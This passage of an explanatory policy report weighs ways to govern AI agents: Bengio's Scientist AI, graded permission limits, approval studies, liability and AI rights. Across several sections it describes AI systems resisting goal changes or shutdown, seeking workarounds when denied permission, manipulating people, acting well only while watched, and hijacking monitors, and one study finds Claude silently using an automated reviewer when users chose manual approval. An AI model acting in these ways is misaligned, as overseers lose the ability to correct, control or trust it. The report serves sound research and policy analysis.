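The 2026 design also reorganises the two networks into a "Predictor" and an "Explainer". The Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. For harder questions, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one, then combines them. The user can read these steps along with the answer.

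The rules also forbid developers to reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happened after its release. This includes choosing between two versions by how accurate their forecasts were in use, since a version could score well by influencing events to match its forecasts. Developers may add those events to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate a formal version of this rule with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where each forecast influences the next step. Left and right are interchangeable here, so the rule requires the Predictor to treat them alike. If its forecasts push the marker right when it is three steps left of centre, they must push it left when it is three steps right. The Predictor therefore cannot steer the marker from both sides toward a spot well to the right of centre. Bengio and colleagues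 acknowledge that it could still steer the marker toward the centre, so the rule does not exclude every kind of steering.

Some forecasts affect the events they predict, no matter how the system learned to make them. If an influential system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy is not enough to choose which one to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in Bengio's design the "scaffold", the ordinary software around the Predictor, makes this choice. The scaffold could, for example, choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Choosing that rule means choosing what should happen in the world, but the programmers have to write the rule down where an auditor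 can read it.

### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

A Predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that take many coordinated steps, such as a plan to escape human control. To help such a plan past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many related questions in a consistent way. They argue that very few of the possible Predictors make this particular pattern of errors, and that nothing in the training favours it. They express the argument as a bound:

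Probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

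These values are also invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R should both be small, but do not measure either. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that C has a limit, so the reassurance comes almost entirely from the assumptions. R would be especially hard to measure because networks with random settings almost never predict well, so researchers could not easily collect enough accurate ones to inspect.

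The bound covers hidden goals, but not cases where an honest Predictor fails to recognise a danger because it has too little data about it. According to the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, since its training has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. That seems right, but the best solution is only the best conclusion from the available data, so more computing cannot make up for missing evidence.

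A Predictor's answers might also not reflect everything it had learned. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps with anything the model can put into words, because the Predictor's answer has to depend on the stated steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in those steps. They reply that a network using such beliefs to cause harm would still have to make the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare.

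### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Private donations funded it at first. After a grant that August, The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put its total funding at more than US$35 million. LawZero (2025) said the grant would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

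The Canadian and German governments then became interested. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September 2026, the two governments announced joint funding of up to C$300 million for LawZero, according to the organisation (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that it plans to open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing capacity in Canada. This is a lot of public money for a single approach to AI safety, and much more than LawZero had raised from donors.

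So far, LawZero has mostly published theory. Its *Research* page also lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked it to identify the sentence. The models often did so with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of the types of disturbance they tested during training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it has little bearing on whether Scientist AI would work.

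According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. The guardrail would check the actions of commercial systems such as Claude and Google's Gemini. In July, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. That suggests much of this training and evaluation still lay ahead.

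LawZero has not yet demonstrated its main claim that a system trained this way can be both very capable and free of goals. The 2026 paper sets requirements for labelling facts and claims but gives no finished method. Its safety argument assumes that developers do not start from an existing language model, so LawZero could not build Scientist AI on a commercial model and may have to pay for much of that training again. The slot-machine test of the guardrail involved only 1,024 possible theories, few enough for a computer to check one by one. A guardrail that can handle them may still fail to judge whether an agent's email or software patch would hurt someone.

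### Questions about how to reach a goal

In *AI Scientists*, Bengio concedes that the network that answers questions, which he calls the "AI Agent", could direct actions. If a user asks it how to achieve a goal and includes the latest readings from a camera or other sensor, it can answer with the next action. A short program could carry out that action and ask again, much as Auto-GPT did with GPT-4. Bengio considers the network that generates theories safer because it has no machinery for answering such questions directly.

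In its later design, LawZero responds by putting any goal in the scaffold. A person has to write the goal down, other people can inspect it, and the guardrail checks what the system proposes to do. The Predictor itself would have no reason to prevent a shutdown. This is an improvement on an agent with goals that emerged in training and that nobody can read.

But a Predictor that answers honestly can still be used to build a dangerous agent. Suppose a program repeatedly queries the Predictor for the action most likely to maximise a company's profits, then carries it out. If avoiding shutdown would help, an accurate Predictor will predict that. The incentive comes from the goal and the facts, so it can arise even if the Predictor has no goals of its own. The guardrail would have to block the resulting action, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built around the Predictor for future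 work. Anyone with a commercial reason to build such an agent could do so unless the organisation controlling the Predictor restricted access.

### Users with bad aims

An accurate system with no goals of its own could still help someone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the guardrail could check answers as well as actions, and withhold any that would probably lead to harm. This might stop an ordinary user, but the operator sets the limit and could remove the check. The 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse from its argument.

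A critic might also argue that if Scientist AI greatly advances technology but leaves every decision to people, the results will depend on how wise and decent those people are, and many people have not used powerful technology well. On this view, researchers should instead work out how to give AI good ethical judgement. If they succeeded, they would have little reason to prevent it from acting.

Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict instead of acting, is attractive mainly because nobody has found a reliable way to give an AI agent the values its developers intend. A mistake about an agent's values could be impossible to correct if the agent resists, whereas people can at least try to restrain one another through laws and institutions. Scientist AI would not resolve human conflicts, but it would avoid adding a capable machine with its own aims.

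### The limits of approximation

The guardrail also depends on a calculation that no computer can do exactly, because there are too many possible theories about the world. Bengio argued in 2023 that large neural networks can approximate it by generating one theory at a time, and that the approximation improves as the networks grow and train for longer. He described the path forward as "fairly clear".

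Small errors in probability can change the guardrail's decision when the danger comes from an unlikely theory. If the guardrail in the patch example gave the hidden flaw a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.01, and the probability of the most likely theory rose by the same amount, the average risk would fall to 0.00099, just below the limit, and the guardrail would allow the patch. Even with the flaw's probability at 0.01, a guardrail that generated 100 theories at random, in proportion to their probability, would miss the flaw about 37% of the time. It could search specifically for dangerous theories, as Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2024, but they listed how to do this efficiently as an open problem.

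The 2026 paper recommends adding a safety margin and refusing to answer when the uncertainty is large. In the slot machine example, an agent that was too cautious could hardly do anything. A company that loses money each time the guardrail blocks a harmless action will want to raise the limit.

Errors are more dangerous when an agent is looking for them. The 2024 paper asks how developers could ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the guardrail's risk estimates. The definition of harm could also have loopholes. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that theirs does not need to be perfect, because training never rewards the Predictor for getting around it. This argument is good for a Predictor that only gives forecasts,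 but weaker for the guardrail LawZero plans to release first, which would have to check agents that other companies trained to pursue goals.

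## The case for allowing agents within graded limits

Under graded limits, an agent might compare fares all day unattended but need a person's confirmation to buy a ticket. Supporters would restrict particular actions, settings and lengths of time so that people can focus on the few steps that could do lasting damage.

OpenAI published an early version of the idea in 2023, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A better model would not have made this mistake. But the company running the assistant could also have prevented it by requiring approval for purchases, the user by refusing to let the assistant buy anything, and the airline by asking for a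 human's consent. Because each of them could blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted the industry to agree on basic practices, so that it would be clear who had failed to follow them. They warned that these practices would not be enough for catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

The approach had wide support by 2026. In May, more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society met in Singapore and produced a consensus report on safety research. It borrows Aguirre's three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) and recommends research on limiting each one. The main method for limiting autonomy is sandboxing, or running an agent where it can reach only part of a computer or network. In a companion report on agents, the participants accept that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. They propose requiring human decisions at points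 chosen by how risky and reversible the next action is, and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

Security specialists have similar priorities. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most to protect AI systems, and detailed permissions for agents came third in importance. (One of the co-authors helped found a company that sells tools for monitoring agents.)

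### The main tools

The simplest limit is to withhold permissions that a task does not require. An agent that researches fares needs a web browser but no payment card. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a more detailed arrangement for agents that help scientists run large computations. By default, these agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit a computing job or to change files anywhere else. The developers restricted changes to other files because an agent could otherwise edit its own settings and give itself wider permissions. Although a change to a settings file is easy to undo, it may allow later actions that are hard to undo.

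Sandboxing also lets an agent ask for approval less often, because mistakes inside the sandbox matter less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. But sandboxing also makes extra work for the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

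When an agent needs a risky permission, a person can approve each use of it. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent decides that it needs help. A checkpoint before payment works even if the agent is wrongly confident. Escalation can catch a problem nobody planned for, but only if the agent notices it. Existing agents may not ask for help often enough. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts.

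A time limit would make an agent stop periodically until a person reviews its work and lets it continue, as Shavit and colleagues suggested. Such a limit would have affected few people at the start of 2026. Anthropic found that only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes in January, though that cutoff had been under 25 minutes the previous October.

Activity logs take less of the user's time than approvals, because the agent keeps working while it records what it does. They are most useful for actions that people can still reverse when they read the log. A log of the cheesecake assistant's purchase would have explained the charge but would not have recovered the money.

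Finally, people need a way to stop an agent, and the agent should be unable to interfere with that process. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when its user stops it. They suggest that the agent prepare a message in advance telling those two people that the meeting may not happen. Some products also make intervening difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of 5 of the 30 agents it examined could not easily redirect the agent until it had finished.

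### A limit on the number of actions

Osogami proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The reasoning is that developers can remove obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a weapon, from the list of things an agent can do. Each remaining action is harmless in ordinary circumstances, but thousands of them in a carefully planned order might be dangerous. Regulators cannot observe the whole state of the world to see whether an agent is making it more dangerous, but they can count the agent's actions.

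The rule raises the limit one action at a time. Suppose there is good evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries a very low risk of catastrophe. Osogami assumes that one more action would not change the risk much, so sequences of T actions should still carry a low risk, and the regulator allows them. If experience then shows that the risk at T actions is also very low, the limit can rise to T + 1.

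A developer would submit a list of the actions its agent can take, the proposed limit, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached its limit would have to shut down or continue under close human supervision. Limits would differ by type of agent, so one that controls machinery might get a much lower limit than one that writes reports. The count could include only actions with effects outside the system, not internal reasoning.

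Gathering enough evidence for this rule would be hard. An agent with only ten possible actions can combine them into ten billion sequences of ten, so nobody could test them all. The regulator would have to rely on a sample, which might miss the dangerous sequences if they are rare. Counting actions is also difficult, because a single command can start a program that sends a thousand messages. Osogami leaves open which actions should count, and has no solution for separate agents whose actions combine by chance.

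The length of an agent's sequence of actions is a rough guide to its danger. An agent that transfers a company's savings in its first action does more harm than one that reads ten thousand web pages. Osogami acknowledges this and argues only that longer sequences give an agent more ways to cause harm. The proposal therefore works best as an addition to narrow permissions. It would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends.

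### Reviewing 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions while preparing a company's monthly accounts, and a person needs 15 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 50 minutes, which could be most of the time the agent was meant to save. If only five are irreversible, such as payments to suppliers, reviewing just those takes 75 seconds.

The difference is greater for people who run many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use run about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. If each agent took one action a minute, a person would need almost 18 hours to review a day's actions at 15 seconds each.

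But the review takes 75 seconds only if someone has already identified the right five actions. If the software recognises only four, the person spends a minute on review and the fifth payment goes out unchecked. The company could set the software to flag anything doubtful. If it flagged 20 actions, including all five irreversible ones, the review would take five minutes, which still seems worthwhile. Fifteen seconds may also be too short to judge a payment. At two minutes each, the five payments would take ten minutes.

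Software cannot always tell from a command whether its effects are reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the approval request had not given users enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but permits whatever code is in the script. Effects also depend on circumstances. Uploading code to a company's private storage is ordinary work, but uploading it to a public site could reveal trade secrets, and deleting the public copy would not help if someone had already downloaded it.

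Two reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible one. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup to free space, then overwrites the original files. The user could recover from either action alone, because the originals would survive the first and the backup would survive the second, but together they destroy the data. Software that assessed each action in isolation would miss this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action. To do that reliably, the software would have to check the current state of the files, including whether the backup still exists.

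### How well people check

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system instead of checking its work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people monitor automation less closely when busy with other tasks, and pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. Both conditions are common when someone supervises an agent.

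Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because they used agents more. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the results suggest that careful people can overlook an agent's actions because they are concentrating on its finished work.

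The best evidence on how often people catch a dangerous action comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests, which could be reasonable because most commands are safe. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

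The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own project, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automated reviewer was better. But people would have to be several times more careful at work than in the test to close the gap.

Testers also became less attentive over time. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports asking less often, as in the accounting example, but the company could expect only a limited gain, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Cutting requests from 200 to five would prevent fatigue but would not ensure that anyone understood the remaining five.

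People may do better with decisions they can understand as a whole. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans people would catch, but it does show that they do not approve everything automatically. A user could approve a plan to pay five named suppliers, and the software could then block payments to anyone else.

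*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing whether human approval of agents' actions works in each company that relies on it. An assessor would measure how long people take to approve actions and how often they change or reject them. The assessor would also insert proposals with serious errors, and block those actions before they could do harm. If people approve almost everything without looking, the agent is more autonomous than the company claims in its policy. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent officially at level 4, where the user approves important actions, would in practice be close to level 5. A regulator could require a minimum score on such a test, which would be more useful than requiring a person to press a button.

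### Commercial pressure

Supporters of a prohibition can reply that graded limits will not last. Companies gain from agents that work without interruption, so they have a reason to loosen each limit once customers find it annoying. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues worried that a software company might stop supervising its coding agents because it thought a rival had done so, even if both would have preferred to be careful.

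Claude Code's recent history fits this prediction fairly well. When Anthropic released *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) in March, manual approval was still the default. In auto mode, an automated reviewer decides instead of the user. The mode became available to all users in July and the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes, though more productive teams may have turned it on sooner.

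Many users had loosened the limits before the company did. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files, 80 involved users who had let the agent proceed without asking. Some of these users faced hundreds of permission requests in a session.

Users who want to approve an agent's actions themselves may not be able to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. Claude sometimes used an automated reviewer without telling the user, even when the user had selected "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft this way. A draft does little harm, but the setting did not do what its name suggested. The researchers also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

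Supporters of graded limits can answer that replacing manual approval with a stronger automated check is an improvement. In the experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. The reviewer also seems to do better in ordinary use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

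The automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After improvements, it missed 7% of the attacks that an outside testing company designed to fool it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

None of this obliges a company to keep its reviewer strict if customers complain or a competitor offers fewer interruptions. A legal minimum would help, since every company would then face the same cost, and some statutes already require a person to make certain decisions. Commercial pressure is therefore a strong reason not to leave graded limits to companies. It also weakens the case for a prohibition, because companies would have an even greater incentive to resist one.

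### Agents that behave well only while watched

Cohen's concern about testing also applies to graded limits if regulators or companies give an agent more freedom as it builds a good record. The Singapore participants' proposal to relax approval for reliable agents has this weakness, and so does Osogami's rule, since a long record of safe short sequences might only show that the agent was waiting.

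Some limits do not depend on the agent's good behaviour, so they are useful even if nobody can tell whether its past behaviour was sincere. An agent without a card number or access to a bank account cannot pay for anything directly. An automated reviewer can check every action, so the agent never has a chance to misbehave unwatched. Osogami's small extensions would limit how much an agent could do the first time it stopped cooperating.

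A capable agent might still find a way around these limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that existing agents already look for workarounds when a user denies them permission, because their developers designed them to keep working. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated reviewer stopped it. Claude was apparently trying to finish its task, but an agent trying to escape could search for gaps in the same way.

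Shavit and colleagues describe a gap that would be harder to close. An agent that is allowed to send email but forbidden to take some other action could persuade a person to take that action for it. They suggest restricting the agent to monitored channels. The monitor could also fail, particularly if it is a similar AI model, because a malicious message that takes control of the agent might also take control of the monitor.

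Graded limits therefore have the most support as a remedy for mistakes by existing agents, such as a wrong purchase or a deleted folder. There is much less evidence about systems that can plan around their restrictions. The Singapore companion report explicitly excludes agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, the kind that worry Cohen most. A government could apply graded limits to ordinary agents and still prohibit the long-term planners he describes, if its regulators could tell the two apart.

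## The case for letting agents act

Opponents of special restrictions think supporters underestimate what people lose when an agent has to wait for approval. They point to driverless cars, which already seem to prevent injuries, and to the searching and bargaining that agents could take over. Some think the fear of losing control of AI is exaggerated. Others share that fear but expect lawsuits or contracts to reduce the danger better than a prohibition would.

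### Crashes without a driver

The best evidence that autonomy can save lives comes from Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. Remote workers can help a Waymo car interpret a confusing scene, but a car in traffic cannot wait for a person to approve each turn, so the realistic alternative to its autonomy is a human driver.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police records of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None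 of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it is Waymo's own research and the company supplied the mileage.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
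| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

That amounts to 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about one fewer for every five million miles. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48%, and they made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that a national study found went unreported. The true share may differ from city to city. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers as well as old cars. The age of the cars does not seem to explain much of the reduction, since a study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and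 Waymo found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers of recent models.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators that report to the US government, which does not require mileage data. The results are consistent with Waymo's, but this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

If the reductions are real, delay will lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. An opponent of restrictions could make the same argument about agents that diagnose diseases or run power grids.

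### From cars to other agents

The record covers a narrow kind of driving, with no freeways and only cities that get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to test statistically whether they cause fewer deaths alone, as opposed to deaths and serious injuries combined.

Waymo's software had done very well on city streets, but it ran into trouble on freeways. California barred the company's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break. Waymo said the construction incident involved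 no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Within days it also issued two federal safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

Drawing conclusions about general-purpose agents is even harder. Driving exposure can be measured in miles, and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. An agent that writes code and negotiates contracts has no obvious unit of exposure or agreed bad outcome to count. A driving system also has little opportunity to plan an escape from human control, so Cohen's concern about agents that behave well only during tests hardly applies to it.

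Aguirre's scheme already allows for this difference, because a car is strong only in autonomy and its developer could train it freely. The crash data therefore count strongly against any rule that a person must approve every action, but only weakly against a ban on general long-term planners. Supporters of graded limits can also cite Waymo, because the company expands through closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, and California could stop its freeway trips without ending its service in cities.

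### The cost of using a market

A company that needs translations every week may hire a translator instead of finding a new freelancer for each job. Finding the freelancer, agreeing on a price and checking the work all take time. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such transaction costs help explain why firms exist.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically. Agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance for very little money per transaction. If so, companies might outsource much of the work they now do in-house.

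People would use an agent because it makes better decisions than they do, or because it makes acceptable ones with far less effort. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once, keep looking for weeks, and take on jobs that would not be worth a person's time. It could also draw on experience from millions of sales to help someone who buys a home once a decade and normally faces professionals who trade every day. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in markets like housing and employment, where people already pay human agents or rely on matching websites.

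An agent also needs to know what its user wants. In one experiment, people who do paid online tasks wrote down their preferences. One liked puzzles and refused any task that took over 30 minutes, paid less than $10 an hour or required an audio recording. A language model could rank the available tasks from this description and reasonably guess that the person would dislike recording video too. Selling a house is fairly easy to delegate this way because the seller mainly cares about price and speed. Buying one is harder because buyers care about many things and may not be able to name them all. Better models can reduce misunderstandings, but they cannot act on a preference that the user never expressed, which is a reason to let the buyer see the house before the agent signs anything.

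Agents would keep much of their benefit under a rule requiring human approval for purchases and contracts. Shahidi and colleagues' main example of an existing agent is Deep Research, a Google product that searches the web and writes a report. It doesn't pay for anything or sign anything, so the rule would not affect it. More of the benefit would be lost later. Shahidi and colleagues expect companies to start by giving agents single steps in existing processes, and eventually to redesign those processes so that agents deal directly with other agents. If two agents can settle a delivery contract in seconds, waiting an hour for a manager on each side to approve it would remove most of the gain in speed.

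### When every applicant has an agent

Cheap transactions can also make a market worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one more job application is worth $5 to an applicant, given its small chance of success. Writing it would take an hour that the applicant values at $20, so the applicant doesn't bother. An agent can write and send it for ten cents, which makes it worthwhile. But if the employer spends $6 of staff time reading a useless application, the two sides together are $1.10 worse off. The applicant has no reason to care about the employer's $6, and anyone who sends fewer applications will be at a disadvantage to those who send more.

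Shahidi and colleagues think this congestion has begun. Many firms report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years. Even if employers used AI to read them, a careful letter would no longer show that the applicant had made an effort. The same could happen to product listings, reviews and negotiating offers, which may all start to sound alike. Shahidi and colleagues also foresee problems with bias, privacy and consumer protection, and disputes over who is to blame when an agent fails.

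They also see agents as part of the solution, because agents would make new market rules practical by lowering the cost of verifying identity, collecting preferences and enforcing commitments. For instance, a job site could limit each verified person to 20 applications a month and let the person's agent choose the employers. Such a rule restricts agents, though not to prevent loss of control. The transaction-cost argument is thus a good reason not to make people approve every message, but agents would still need rules.

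### Whether the goals are their own

Sceptics question the danger itself. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology and distracts from it. He also argues that the misbehaviour researchers have produced in laboratories does not show that machines have goals of their own.

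In experiments on AI agents, researchers often give a model a goal, put an obstacle in front of it and leave a forbidden route open. There is a good case that a model taking this route is pursuing the goal it was given, in a way its testers did not want, rather than an ambition of its own. The fault may lie in the instructions or the training, and developers can try to correct it as they would other faulty software. A government that prepared for machines with ambitions might meanwhile neglect more ordinary harms, such as an agent wrongly rejecting a loan application.

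In NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, also calls AGI a convenient fiction. But Togelius sees a greater risk in people leaving so much of their thinking to AI that little room remains for human excellence. Someone with that worry could reject the warnings about a machine takeover and still not want agents to make more decisions.

The three incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology described in 2026 weaken part of the sceptical case, because they involved real systems and not only staged experiments. But the Claude agent's manipulation of people during a permitted test fits the idea of a model pursuing an assigned goal by unwanted means. Counting incidents cannot establish whether agents act on purposes of their own, because the total includes agents that delete files to finish an assigned job as well as any that might delete them for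 another purpose.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein draw the opposite conclusion from laboratory experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. A sceptic may be right that those goals also came from training, which people designed, but this does not answer Bengio's argument about avoiding shutdown, which applies equally to a goal that a person assigned.

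The more important questions are whether an agent would keep going when people tried to stop it, and whether it could succeed. The sceptics have a better case on the second, since nobody permanently lost control of a model in any of the three incidents. This is some reassurance about the models of 2026, but much weaker evidence about later ones, because AI is improving quickly.

### Paying for harm afterwards

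Governments could also let companies release agents without special permission but make the companies pay for any damage the agents cause. Suppose an agent earns its developer $10 million a year and causes $2 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $500,000 would prevent most of that harm. A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard and keep selling the agent. A ban would prevent the harm but eliminate the $10 million in earnings. The regulator doesn't need to know which safeguard works best, because the developer has a financial reason to find out.

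Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was not careless, so victims do not have to prove what went wrong inside a complicated system. Opponents of restrictions would rely on strict liability instead of a cap and licences, while Aguirre wants all three.

Liability works best when harms are frequent enough for insurers to predict and small enough for companies to afford. Driverless cars come close to meeting both conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses how to price an operator's liability when its cars start driving in new conditions. It can draw on research into insurance claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars. An insurer would struggle to find a similar record for an agent that can take on almost any task.

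Catastrophes are a more serious problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $5 billion has an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, and it would refuse to spend $10 million on a safeguard that eliminated the danger. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could cover, and no court could award damages if an agent killed everyone.

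Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that laws designed to hold people accountable will fail once AI systems operate without human oversight. That seems too strong for compensation, because a court can order a company to pay for what its agent did even if nobody at the company was watching. The threat of having to pay can also discourage the company from releasing the agent, but it has little effect after the company has lost control, because its managers can no longer stop the agent.

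### Contracts between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein would deal with AI systems directly, by giving them some of the legal rights that corporations have. Their proposal is for future systems that can reason strategically, have at least moderate power and have goals that differ from people's. They take the danger from such systems seriously, so the proposal makes little sense to someone who agrees with Mueller that there are no machine goals to worry about.

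Under current law, such a system would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped only 40% with the company's, the company would want to switch it off or reprogram it, since a replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth much more. The system would expect this, so it would have a reason to resist. People would respond with more force, perhaps with the government's help. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

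The payoffs below are invented to show how this works. The first number in each pair is what people get, and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

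Threatening the AI with punishment would hardly change this, because it already expects people to switch it off. As AI became more capable, people could not credibly promise to respect its legal right not to be switched off. They would also lose whatever the AI gained from that right.

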